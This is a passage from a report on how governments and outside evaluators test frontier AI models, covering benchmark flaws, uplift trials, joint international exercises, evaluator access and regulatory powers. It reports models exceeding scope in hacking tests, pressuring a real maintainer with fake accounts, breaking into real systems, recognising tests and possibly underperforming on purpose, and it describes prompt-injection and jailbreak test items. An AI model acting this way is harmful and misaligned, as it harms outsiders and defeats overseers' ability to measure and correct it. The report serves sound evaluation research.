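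Leaked test questions make a model look more capable than it is. On a test of hacking ability, this overstates the danger, but on a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, it could make an unsafe model look safe. Leaks also make comparisons between two countries' models unreliable if only one model was trained on the questions.

Faulty marking can make a model look less capable than it is. OpenAI asked engineers to examine 138 SWE-bench Verified problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%), even though three experts had checked every problem when OpenAI compiled the benchmark. Some of the marking tests, for instance, rejected correct repairs for not using a function name that the instructions never mentioned. If no model could solve those 82 problems fairly,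 the highest fair score on the 500-problem benchmark would be about 84%. The best reported score was 80.9%.

Expert-written questions have similar faults. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a widely used test of expert knowledge, and found that the reference answers to 16 of them were incorrect or physically impossible.

A test also becomes less informative when models solve nearly all of it. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks in UK AISI's set of narrow hacking exercises, so UK AISI could put only a very vague upper limit on their ability. The longest exercise would take a person 12 hours, so the 14-hour horizon is already an extrapolation. Leaked test questions make this problem worse. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that easy questions are more likely than hard ones to appear word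 for word in training data. Most of the useful information then comes from a few hard, unseen questions, and averaging over the whole test hides it.

### From test scores to real harm

A model can score well on a fair test without being much help to someone who wants to cause harm. Leading models outperform experts on several biology benchmarks. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether such models also give novices practical help. They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to work through tasks that modelled the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. All of them had the internet, and about half also had leading AI models with their safety filters switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

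Computer-based tests gave very different results. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that access to AI raised novices' accuracy on biology questions from about 5% to over 17%. A regulator who saw only that study would probably have been much more worried than one who saw only the laboratory trial.

The laboratory trial still leaves open the possibility that AI helps. So few people finished that the 95% confidence interval for the success rate with AI ran from about a quarter of the rate without AI to 2.6 times that rate. The group with AI also got further. For 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of that group completed the step.

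The trial used models from mid-2025. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, analysed the participants' conversations with these models and found that the advice was frequently wrong. Models from 2026 gave more accurate advice. This suggests that wrong advice held the novices back, as well as their lack of hands-on skill, but only a new trial could show whether better advice would help more of them finish.

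### Models that recognise a test

Models sometimes notice signs that they are being tested, and this can change how they behave. A model may also underperform on purpose, or its owner may make it do so, in which case a low score reveals little about its ability. The most detailed recent evidence on whether models recognize testing comes from tests of their behavior rather than their capabilities.

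In July 2026, UK AISI gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with a live internet connection and its cyber safeguards switched off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project unrelated to the exercise, then created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs. UK AISI says no real-world harm resulted.

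The institute later replayed the incident in a simulation, described in UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). The full results are in a technical report by Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The researchers restarted Mythos 5 from a summary of its work just before the attack, adding up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person outside the exercise. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run they observed, even with all 16 additions. When they also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

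The researchers also stopped the exercise and asked Mythos 5 directly about the attack. After about four additions, it answered more than half the time that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. An inspector who only interviewed the model would have been reassured.

In a second experiment, the researchers ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking exercises and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. Two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in 0.3% and 0%.

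The newer Anthropic models appear much safer, but the possibility of a behaviour test also came up far more often in their written reasoning. It came up in only 2% of Mythos 5's runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether the newer models behave better or are better at recognising such tests. GPT-5.5 also scored 0%, but when it stopped, its reasoning was mainly about practical obstacles, so it might have gone further in an easier setting.

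GPT-6 Astra's result is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning correctly described its tool results as fabricated. The model might show more restraint on the real internet, but the simulation cannot show whether it would. In the July incident, Mythos 5's reasoning described a real person as part of the exercise, on grounds that the researchers judged invalid. They therefore recommend that evaluators treat misbehaviour as important evidence even when a model's reasoning describes the setting as simulated.

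The researchers could study this only because they had the models' full written reasoning, which may not reflect what drives a model's behaviour. They are trying to make their simulations more realistic, but GPT-6 Astra recognised the replay so often that they left the model out of the results.

### How well the proposed remedies work

Human uplift studies, such as the laboratory trial, are slow and need many people. Hong and colleagues published their results almost six months after their trial ended, and by then companies had released newer models. The trial was also too small for such a rare outcome. By a standard calculation, researchers would need about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of the 6.6% success rate. Most earlier studies were much smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026)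 compares studies that include a laboratory pilot with ten participants and a trial with 30 experts. Recording each step, as Hong and colleagues did, yields more information from the same number of people.

Keeping test questions secret protects against memorisation. Kelly and colleagues have published only 112 of their 544 questions, and OpenAI recommends tests that experts write privately. But *Benchmark Contamination* (2026) points out that a private test addresses only one cause of inflated scores. For example, a model with a web browser may still find useful material during the test. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faulty questions.

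Two institutes can compare their results more fairly if they agree on a fixed budget for elicitation, but that budget will still underestimate newer models by more than older ones. UK AISI is therefore trying to define "minimum informative budgets", which testers would find by raising the budget until further increases no longer help a model complete harder tasks. The institute is still developing this method, along with ways to predict results at large budgets from runs at smaller ones. A score that levels off does not prove an upper bound, because the cause may be the test's own rules, such as a limit on the number of turns.

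Repeat testing has stronger evidence behind it. Kelly and colleagues used it to find differences in dependability, and o3's repeated failures led OpenAI to discover the faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified. However, repetition cannot correct a flaw that affects every run. If a model recognises a test, more repeats will only measure its behaviour in tests more precisely.

Safety margins are meant to cover the remaining error, and UK AISI's figures give some idea of how large they would have to be. Raising the token budget multiplied the estimated hacking horizon by seven, or nearly three doublings. The institute had previously estimated, using the smaller budget, that the horizon doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, the difference between the two budgets equals about 13 months of progress, which a regulator would have to add to any allowance for forecasting errors. This figure applies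 only to hacking, and on the medical benchmark, tokens beyond the usual limit made little difference. A single margin for all capabilities would therefore be too wide for some and too narrow for others.

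## What have governments learned from testing models together?

When institutes in several countries test the same model, each chooses its own token budget, prompts, software and marking rules. The testing network has run three joint exercises to find out how much these choices matter. These exercises are the closest governments have come to multilateral validation, because several of them worked out together which conclusions their scores could support.

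### A forum for government testers

Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, with the US as its first chair. China is not a member. According to NIST's fact sheet on the launch (2024), the members agreed to cooperate on safety research, testing practices, common ways of interpreting results, and sharing information with more countries. In their mission statement (2024), they call themselves "technical organisations". The network is a forum and has no power to make companies hand over models or to issue binding verdicts.

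The British and American institutes both dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025. At a meeting in Vancouver that July, some members of the network blocked a proposal to rename it too (Yoo, 2025, *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*). The members renamed it at a meeting in San Diego in December, and the UK became coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025) presents the change as a renewed focus on the science of measurement. The US also has a more political aim. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that American participation should promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence".

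| Exercise | Who took part | Models | What they tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | The US, UK and Singapore ran the tests, with input from other members | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan and the UK led; the US contributed to the analysis | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages, hacking |
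| July 2025 | Every member except the US | Four unnamed models, plus two as judges | Agents: data leaks and fraud in nine languages, hacking |

### One model, three scores

In the first exercise, three institutes tested Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights Meta had published. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Singapore initially measured a score of 89.9%, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4%. The scores differed although all three institutes had shown the model eight worked examples, and Singapore and the US had used the same eight.

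The institutes then exchanged code and output logs and read the transcripts together, as they describe in *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024). They traced the gap to how their software extracted the final answer from the model's text and to limits on how much the model could write. More than 60% of the errors Singapore first recorded came from the test set-up, and its corrected score was 96.2%.

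Debugging could not close the gap between the institutes' scores on SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer in the passage. The US institute measured 82.7 out of 100, Singapore's 77.5 and the UK's 73.3. They had deliberately used different prompts: the US institute spent extra time refining its instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, while the other two gave it basic instructions. All three scores can be correct, because a score after careful prompting measures something different from a score with basic instructions. The institutes found it more informative to report the spread of scores across prompts, and a government comparing two countries' results would also need to see that spread.

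They also acknowledged that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy to separate the best models. They had chosen the tests to study the testing process. The exercise therefore showed only that separate laboratories can get nearly the same score.

### The same questions in ten languages

For the second exercise, members translated more than 6,000 prompts from English into nine languages. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. Singapore ran them on Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Another model, called an AI judge, scored the answers, and then people who knew each language scored them again.

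Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, report that people found 85.1% of one model's answers acceptable on average, and 73.7% of the other's. The paper does not identify which model was which. Safeguards usually worked slightly better in English, but on privacy, the share of one model's answers found acceptable was about 14 percentage points lower in English than in its best other language.

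The judge disagreed with people on 18.9% of Japanese answers and 15.0% of Telugu ones, but on at most 5% of answers in four of the ten languages. The most common cause was an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information anyway, because the judge often detected only the warning.

Some prompts also tested different things in different countries. Canadian annotators noticed that a question about T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* no longer tested for copyright violation under Canadian law, because the poem's copyright had expired there in 2016. Two governments could therefore correctly score the same response differently.

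A separate strand, led by the UK, tested Mistral Large on Cybench and on a French hacking benchmark. Japan and South Korea translated the tasks to see whether the model's hacking ability depended on the language. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) gives no hacking scores, but it reports that this time the members agreed on prompts and a single testing tool, the UK's Inspect, before they started, and spent less time reconciling their results afterwards.

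### Agents that leak data or commit fraud

The third exercise moved from chatbots to agents, models that plan a task, use tools and carry it out by themselves. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes it in full. The US is missing from the list of participants, and the published accounts don't explain why. It was still in the network. The Australian government lists it among those present in Vancouver, where members released the results, and the testers used CAISI's version of Cybench.

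Singapore led the work on leaks and fraud. It gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages, with simulated tools such as email and banking. In some tasks, the user asked for something plainly harmful, such as a fake identity. In others, the request was innocent, but a file the agent had to open contained a hidden instruction to send the user's money or data to a stranger. The remaining tasks were innocent but easy to carry out carelessly, such as sending private information to one of two contacts with the same name.

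The larger agent, Model A, passed 46% of tasks on average, and the smaller Model B passed 23%. In the earlier chatbot exercise, the best results had reached about 99%. Agents may well be less safe than chatbots, but the two exercises also used different models and tasks, and these pass rates mix safety with competence. An agent could fail an innocent task because it could not use the tools, and such execution failures occurred in about 30% of innocent tasks in English.

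A model could also appear safe because it lacked competence. On tasks involving sensitive information, Model B did about 8 percentage points better in Farsi than in English. The Canadian testers suspect that it was worse at following hidden instructions in Farsi, and they expect models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. The French testers concluded that a single pass rate across such different tasks is extremely difficult to interpret, and that testers should report results for each type of task separately.

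The sample was also small. With 156 tasks, a pass rate of 40% has a 95% margin of error of about 8 points. The 3-point gap between English and Hindi could easily be due to chance, even with both agents' results combined.

AI judges did worse at grading agents than they had at grading chatbot answers. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, one judge disagreed with people on about 23% of tasks and the other on about 28%. One task asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts, and the judges classed the request as innocent. In another case, a judge noted that the agent had started on a harmful task but still recorded an "outright refusal".

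The judges were too lenient in most languages, but in Mandarin both were stricter than the human annotators, so testers can't fix the problem by applying the same correction to every language. The annotators also sometimes disagreed with each other, for instance on whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the name. Seah and colleagues recommend settling such cases before the test starts and examining every step an agent took, because its reasoning can be unsafe even when the outcome is harmless.

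### Agents that hack

UK AISI, the EU's AI Office and Australia tested two openly released models, Model E and Model F, on two hacking benchmarks, Cybench (40 tasks) and InterCode (79 tasks). They began with a shared baseline of ten attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt, then changed one setting at a time. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results.

The choice of benchmark mattered more than any setting. In one set of runs, Model E solved 67.5% of InterCode tasks and 10.5% of Cybench tasks, while Model F solved 56.5% and 8.2%. An institute would have judged either model fairly good at hacking if it had used only InterCode, but poor if it had used only Cybench.

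Rewording the instructions or removing one tool made no significant difference overall. Agents that lost their Python tool often ran Python from the command line instead, although they used far more tokens. Temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, affected only one of the two models. When testers raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's InterCode score fell by about 39%, while Model F's barely changed, perhaps because its other settings already limited the randomness. The full report's closing recommendations swap the two models, and UK AISI's summary repeats the mistake, so a tester who read only the summary would adjust the wrong model.

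Doubling the token limit from 2.5 million to 5 million produced almost no extra successes. Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but it had spent many of them repeating itself. On InterCode and Cybench, 55% of its runs included steps that restated nearly the same reasoning. Model F was more likely to give up. The testers advise raising the limit until the gains stop, though for newer models the gains now continue well beyond 2.5 million tokens.

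The tests also showed the value of running each task more than once. On InterCode, Model F succeeded on some attempts and failed on others in 45 of the 79 tasks, and Model E did so in 39. Two institutes that ran each task once could therefore get different results on about half of the tasks without either making a mistake. The uncertainty in the results shrank over the first five attempts and then levelled off.

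Reading transcripts uncovered faults that the scores did not show. One InterCode task referred to a file as "encrypt.txt" when its name was "encrypt.py", which caused four of ten attempts to fail. Another required a download that could not be reached from the test environment, and both models failed it every time. A keyword search found signs of environment faults in 40% of Model F's failures and 13% of Model E's. A more capable model could often have found another route, so not all of those failures were due to the environment. But the scores probably understate both models' capabilities, and the testers recommend checking that every task is possible before anyone relies on the result.

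### What the members agree on

UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* (2026) sets out eight points of consensus from the members' San Diego discussions, which the members published in February 2026. Several address problems from the exercises. The members agreed that evaluators should decide in advance what they want to find out, and whether they are measuring a model's best performance or its ordinary performance. Evaluators should also check their results for faults, for instance by reading transcripts, state how uncertain the results are, and consider other languages and cultures. Their reports should describe each test separately, in enough detail for others to repeat it, and present the main findings so that non-specialists can understand them.

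The members had not settled whether a test should start from a theory of how an ability leads to harm, what to test first when money is short, how flexible a standard report template should be, how to test a whole AI system as well as the model inside it, or how much to publish.

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises answers that some institutes have since offered. The French institute would start with the decision a test is meant to inform, and run cheap tests before expensive ones. Singapore's institute recommends realistic test environments and marking by a mix of fixed rules, AI judges and people. In *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026), the Canadian institute argues for openness about aims and methods, but would withhold sensitive details such as hacking data sets, material on biological and chemical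 weapons, and successful jailbreaks.

That exception could make joint testing hardest where governments need it most. The institutes closed the GSM8K gap by sharing their code and full transcripts, which they could do freely because the transcripts contained school mathematics. A transcript in which a model explains how to make a pathogen is dangerous in itself, and a government might refuse to share it even with an ally.

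The network's first best-practice document, which the Australian government (2026) published on 24 July, turns some of the agreed points into instructions for outside evaluators. The members advise evaluators to tune prompts on one set of questions and report results on another that they did not look at while tuning. They also recommend checking a sample of an AI judge's marks against human marks, and keeping the judge's logs as well as those of the model being tested.

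The document covers only existing automated tests. It leaves out agents, tests of safeguards, human uplift studies and the interpretation of results. Evaluators who follow it should score models more carefully, but it offers no agreed method for deciding what a score means for public safety, which validation also requires. The members plan to work on agents next.

### Models the network has not tested

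UK AISI's account of the network's July 2026 meeting in Seoul describes the new guidance and the members' papers but doesn't mention a fourth joint exercise. Some members have since arranged to work in pairs. Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese press that Japan and South Korea held their first joint technical workshop in October, with 30 participants. Under the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026), announced the same month, the two governments will share information about frontier risks and explore coordinated evaluations.

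The three exercises are good evidence that government testers can align their methods when they want to, but the conditions were easy. Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 were publicly available, and nothing in the reports suggests that the unnamed models were unreleased. No member was defending its own company against a damaging result, and the testers chose not to name the models behind most of their scores. No one knows how the network would handle a disputed finding about a model that a member government regards as a strategic asset.

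Governments have tested models before release, but outside the network. On 19 November 2024, the day before the network's launch, the US and UK institutes released results from their pre-deployment tests of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes the tests as "separate but complementary". That arrangement now depends more on Washington. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House wanted American officials to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before UK AISI could test them. The UK coordinates the network and has one of its most experienced institutes, so the other members are unlikely to get such models sooner.

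## What access do outside evaluators need, and who grants it?

UK AISI has tested some of the most capable models before their release, but only because the developers allowed it. An outside evaluator needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model, and may also need permission from the developer's home government. The access that the developer and government grant determines which claims the evaluator can check.

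### What each kind of access reveals

| Access | What the evaluator can do | A claim it helps to test |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Send prompts to the model that customers use | "Our product refuses to help with a cyberattack" |
| Queries with safeguards removed | Send the same prompts without filters or refusals | "Our model cannot help a novice carry out an attack" |
| Further training | Fine-tune the model on a dangerous task | "Nobody could cheaply train this ability into our model" |
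| Weights and internal workings | Run, modify and examine the model directly | "Anyone who repeats our test will get our result" |
| Documents, logs and staff | Read test records and internal reports, and question employees | "We ran these tests, and the model caused no incidents in our own offices" |

An evaluator who can only send queries has the same access as a customer. That is enough to check how a product behaves, but when the model refuses a task, the evaluator cannot tell whether it is able to do it. Ordinary accounts also have usage limits. To rule out a success rate above 0.3%, testers need about 1,000 attempts, all of them failures. At UK AISI's larger budget of 50 million tokens per attempt, that comes to 50 billion tokens. The company would have to lift its limits, and someone would have to pay for the computing.

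Removing the safeguards can mean either switching off the filters that many products use to screen prompts and answers, or reducing the model's tendency to refuse. The second requires the company to supply a separate version trained to comply, because the tendency to refuse is part of the model's weights. An evaluator that doesn't know which version it received cannot tell whether a low score reflects the model's limited ability or its safeguards.

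A model without safeguards is also dangerous to test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking evaluations. The models ran without their cyber safeguards, as is standard in such tests. An outside partner had built the evaluations. Claude's instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. In UK AISI's test of Mythos 5, the internet connection was deliberate. Anthropic notes that this was the institute's standard practice at the time but no longer is. A company therefore has good reason to ask how a tester will contain its model.

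Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompting misses. It can also expose a model that is underperforming on purpose, since a few training examples may restore the hidden ability. The company can run this training on its own machines at the evaluator's request, without handing over the weights.

Evaluators who have the weights can examine the model's internals, but current methods for interpreting them are unreliable. A more dependable benefit is that other laboratories can repeat the test on exactly the same model. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, warned that reproducing a test may require the weights. She added that a better harness, the software that connects an agent to its tools, could let a weaker model outperform a stronger one. An evaluator who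 receives the weights without the harness may therefore underestimate what the finished product can do.

Documents, logs and staff are the only good source for claims about what has happened inside a company. Anthropic found its first three break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts with an AI agent. That search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth break-in, from January. Staff discovered the set in August while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. It found no other case as severe.

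No outsider could have discovered the fourth break-in by querying a model. The company found it because it was preparing to show its records to someone else. Checking the flagged transcripts by hand would take six people about 14 years of full-time work, even at one minute per transcript. Outside evaluators will therefore have to use AI to search such records, and they should be able to choose their own tools, because a company's model may be a poor judge of its own misconduct.

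An evaluator can have one kind of access without the others. For example, METR has used company documents to judge risks without having the model weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has the weights but not the developer's logs.

### Time to test

Access also has to come early enough to affect a decision and last long enough for a proper test. The American framework of June 2026 asks developers for up to 30 days with a model before release. That is enough for automated hacking tests, but in the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, volunteers had eight weeks, not counting recruitment and analysis. To finish such a trial before release, evaluators would have to start on an earlier version and then check whether the final model was much stronger.

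Staff may start using a model long before its release, so a review that waits for release can miss months of internal deployment. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in redacted form in August, has a section on the review the company conducts before staff begin using a model. Outside evaluators would need access at the same point to judge whether that review is adequate.

After release, an evaluator needs to know when the company changes the model, its tools or its safeguards. A standing agreement could provide for testing after each major update and smaller tests after minor ones.

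### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR, a non-profit based in California, has been reviewing Anthropic's reports on its own risks since at least 2025. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared both redacted and unredacted drafts. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, using a version that included five passages missing from the public one.

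These reviews have found faults. In May, METR (2026) examined Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development. Part of the evidence came from a staff survey, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also criticised the survey's small sample and the framing of its questions. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but only because of other evidence, including its own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's report alone.

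The review of 20 October dealt with misalignment, the danger that a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of the August report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions after the company's comments.

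METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July 2026. It based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. The internal version contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

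If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, it needs a new assessment each time the models improve. The report covered models as of 15 July, and by the time METR's review appeared 14 weeks later, Anthropic had built Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5. A safety case that rested on good safeguards might have carried over to these newer models.

Jurkovic and colleagues had taken on their review before Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on 15 October, announced much deeper, "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes reports that six METR employees now have company equipment, desks in Anthropic's offices and roughly the same access to internal tools as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic says it cannot veto their findings. It can require redactions in categories set in advance, and it decides which passages fall into them.

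METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The review appeared 16 weeks after 15 July. If the threshold had been set to give six months' warning, more than half of that time would have passed before the public could read the review.

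A companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could state its overall conclusions freely and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence behind them. It also warned that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were uncertain about it.

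More access made METR better informed but did not make its findings easier for others to check. METR could publish its whole review when it had one internal document, but when it had employee-like access, it had to ask readers to trust its interpretation of evidence they could not see. A foreign government might accept METR's interpretation, or it might want its own experts to see the same evidence.

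Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of them. Gyges suggests that METR would probably have to withdraw if it were held to the standards for financial auditors.

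METR's willingness to criticise Anthropic's evidence partly rebuts the charge that it is too close to the company, but METR still has no authority of its own. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank examiners working inside the banks they oversee. Those examiners have a regulator's legal powers, whereas METR depends on Anthropic's invitation. Anthropic has promised a proposal by 15 December 2026 on how governments could support embedded evaluators, including their funding, access and independence.

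### What governments can demand

| Authority | Basis | What it can obtain |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Executive order of June 2026, voluntary | Up to 30 days with certain models before release |
| UK AISI | Agreements with companies, voluntary | Whatever access each company grants |
| EU AI Office | AI Act, binding | Documents and access to general-purpose models, including source code |
| California | SB 53, binding | Published safety frameworks, incident reports, summaries of risks from internal use |

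*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) describes the American framework. Executive Order 14409 directs a small group of national security officials to build a classified test of hacking ability. A model that reaches a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model", and the government asks its developer for early access. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The federation objects that nobody outside can catch an error, and proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the assessments. Currently, a foreign government told that a model fell below the threshold could not judge the test, the threshold or the score.

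*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) reports that the administration finalised the detailed framework in early August but did not publish it. The advocacy group Protect Democracy is suing to obtain information about it (Allen, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, 2026).

Commentators disagree about whether the framework is really voluntary. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, and an analysis on the legal site Just Security argues that the president could not lawfully have created one without an existing or new law from Congress. On this view, a company could refuse and expect the courts to protect it. The opposing view is based on how the government has behaved. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's ... Licensing System*, treats the framework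 as de facto licensing, and the Center for American Progress calls it "voluntary" in name only.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models offline. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that on 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under government pressure, it would first offer GPT-5.6 only to a limited number of users whom federal officials had vetted. A company may have the legal right to decline a test, but after June it could not assume that declining would have no consequences. The system also lacks published criteria for what a licence applicant must show.

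There is a case for keeping the arrangement informal. An article from the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have offered models to CAISI for pre-release testing since 2024, and that many other leading developers later joined them. It warns that any administration could use a compulsory checkpoint as a political weapon. But the June order suggests that a government can also exert political pressure without a formal checkpoint, and with fewer rules to restrain it.

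UK AISI has no legal power to demand a model. It relies on voluntary agreements, and the British government signed memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025. If a company withdraws or its home government objects, the institute has no legal recourse.

The European Union has stronger powers on paper. Its AI Act covers general-purpose models on the EU market, and presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, can demand documents, and can evaluate a model itself if the documents are insufficient or if it is investigating a systemic risk. The Commission can request access to the model through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate it. Under the Act's timetable, these enforcement powers apply from 2 August 2026.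 A company that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The EU has this leverage because companies want to sell there. A company could avoid an inspection by keeping a model off the European market, and the Act largely leaves out models that a developer uses only for its own research or internal work.

California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, is narrower but covers AI use inside the company. It requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, report serious safety incidents to the state, and regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. It also protects employees who report dangers. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes this approach as trusting companies to design their own precautions while enabling public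 bodies to check the results, and notes that New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. Officials who doubt a company's summary can compare it with incident reports and employees' accounts, but SB 53 gives them no right to test the model themselves.

### When a home state cuts off access

The order of 12 June showed how quickly a government can override a company's decision to share a model. It came three days after Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. The Brennan Center (2026), a legal research institute, describes the order as a ban on foreigners using the model, but in practice Anthropic's two most advanced models went offline until 1 July.

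Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision "entirely arbitrary". It says the apparent trigger was a report from Amazon about a jailbreak, and that the government had neither run a formal test nor agreed on a threshold beforehand. The administration was already in conflict with Anthropic, so outsiders could not tell whether safety was the real motive. The best argument for using export controls is that officials who sincerely believed a newly released model was dangerous could act within days, while a new law might take years.

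Whatever its motive, an order against foreign users could also stop a foreign institute in the middle of a test, even if the developer wanted the test to continue. UK AISI ran its exercise with Mythos 5 in July, after the models had returned. Conner lists as an open question whether the unpublished American framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments at all. An international body would therefore need not only agreements with companies but also a promise from the home state, ideally in law, that its export controls will not apply to authorised inspectors.

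### Why companies limit access

Some of the reasons companies limit access are also safety concerns. A thief who copies a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and every extra person or computer with access to the weights creates another opportunity for theft. This risk is a strong argument against sending weights to dozens of national institutes, but a weaker one against letting inspectors work on the company's premises and equipment, as METR does. Engineers are also developing ways to test a model without exposing its weights.

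Trade secrets raise a harder problem. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some, such as details of compute and training, is commercially sensitive. Showing rivals how to speed up their research could make everyone less safe. But a company could also use the risk of helping competitors as a reason to withhold almost any embarrassing evidence about a powerful model, and at present Anthropic decides which passages to redact. An independent arbiter who could read the disputed passages would make the redactions more credible. The arbiter could come from another country, although the company's home government might then object on security grounds.

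Testing can also delay a model's release. Stratfor warns that American limits on releases could slow innovation and let Chinese competitors win. A month's wait may matter a great deal to a company whose rivals release new models every few months. Testers can shorten the delay by starting during training and repeating only the most important tests on the finished model. They can't eliminate it, because they have to check whether the last round of post-training changed what the model can do.

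Some evaluators also lack the skill to use the access they request. Solaiman argues that reviewers need expertise suited to the system. A company could reasonably deny access to an institute that cannot contain a hacking agent. To keep companies from using this as an excuse to choose friendly reviewers, governments could publish the qualifications they expect and require companies to admit anyone who meets them.

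### Models that stay inside the company

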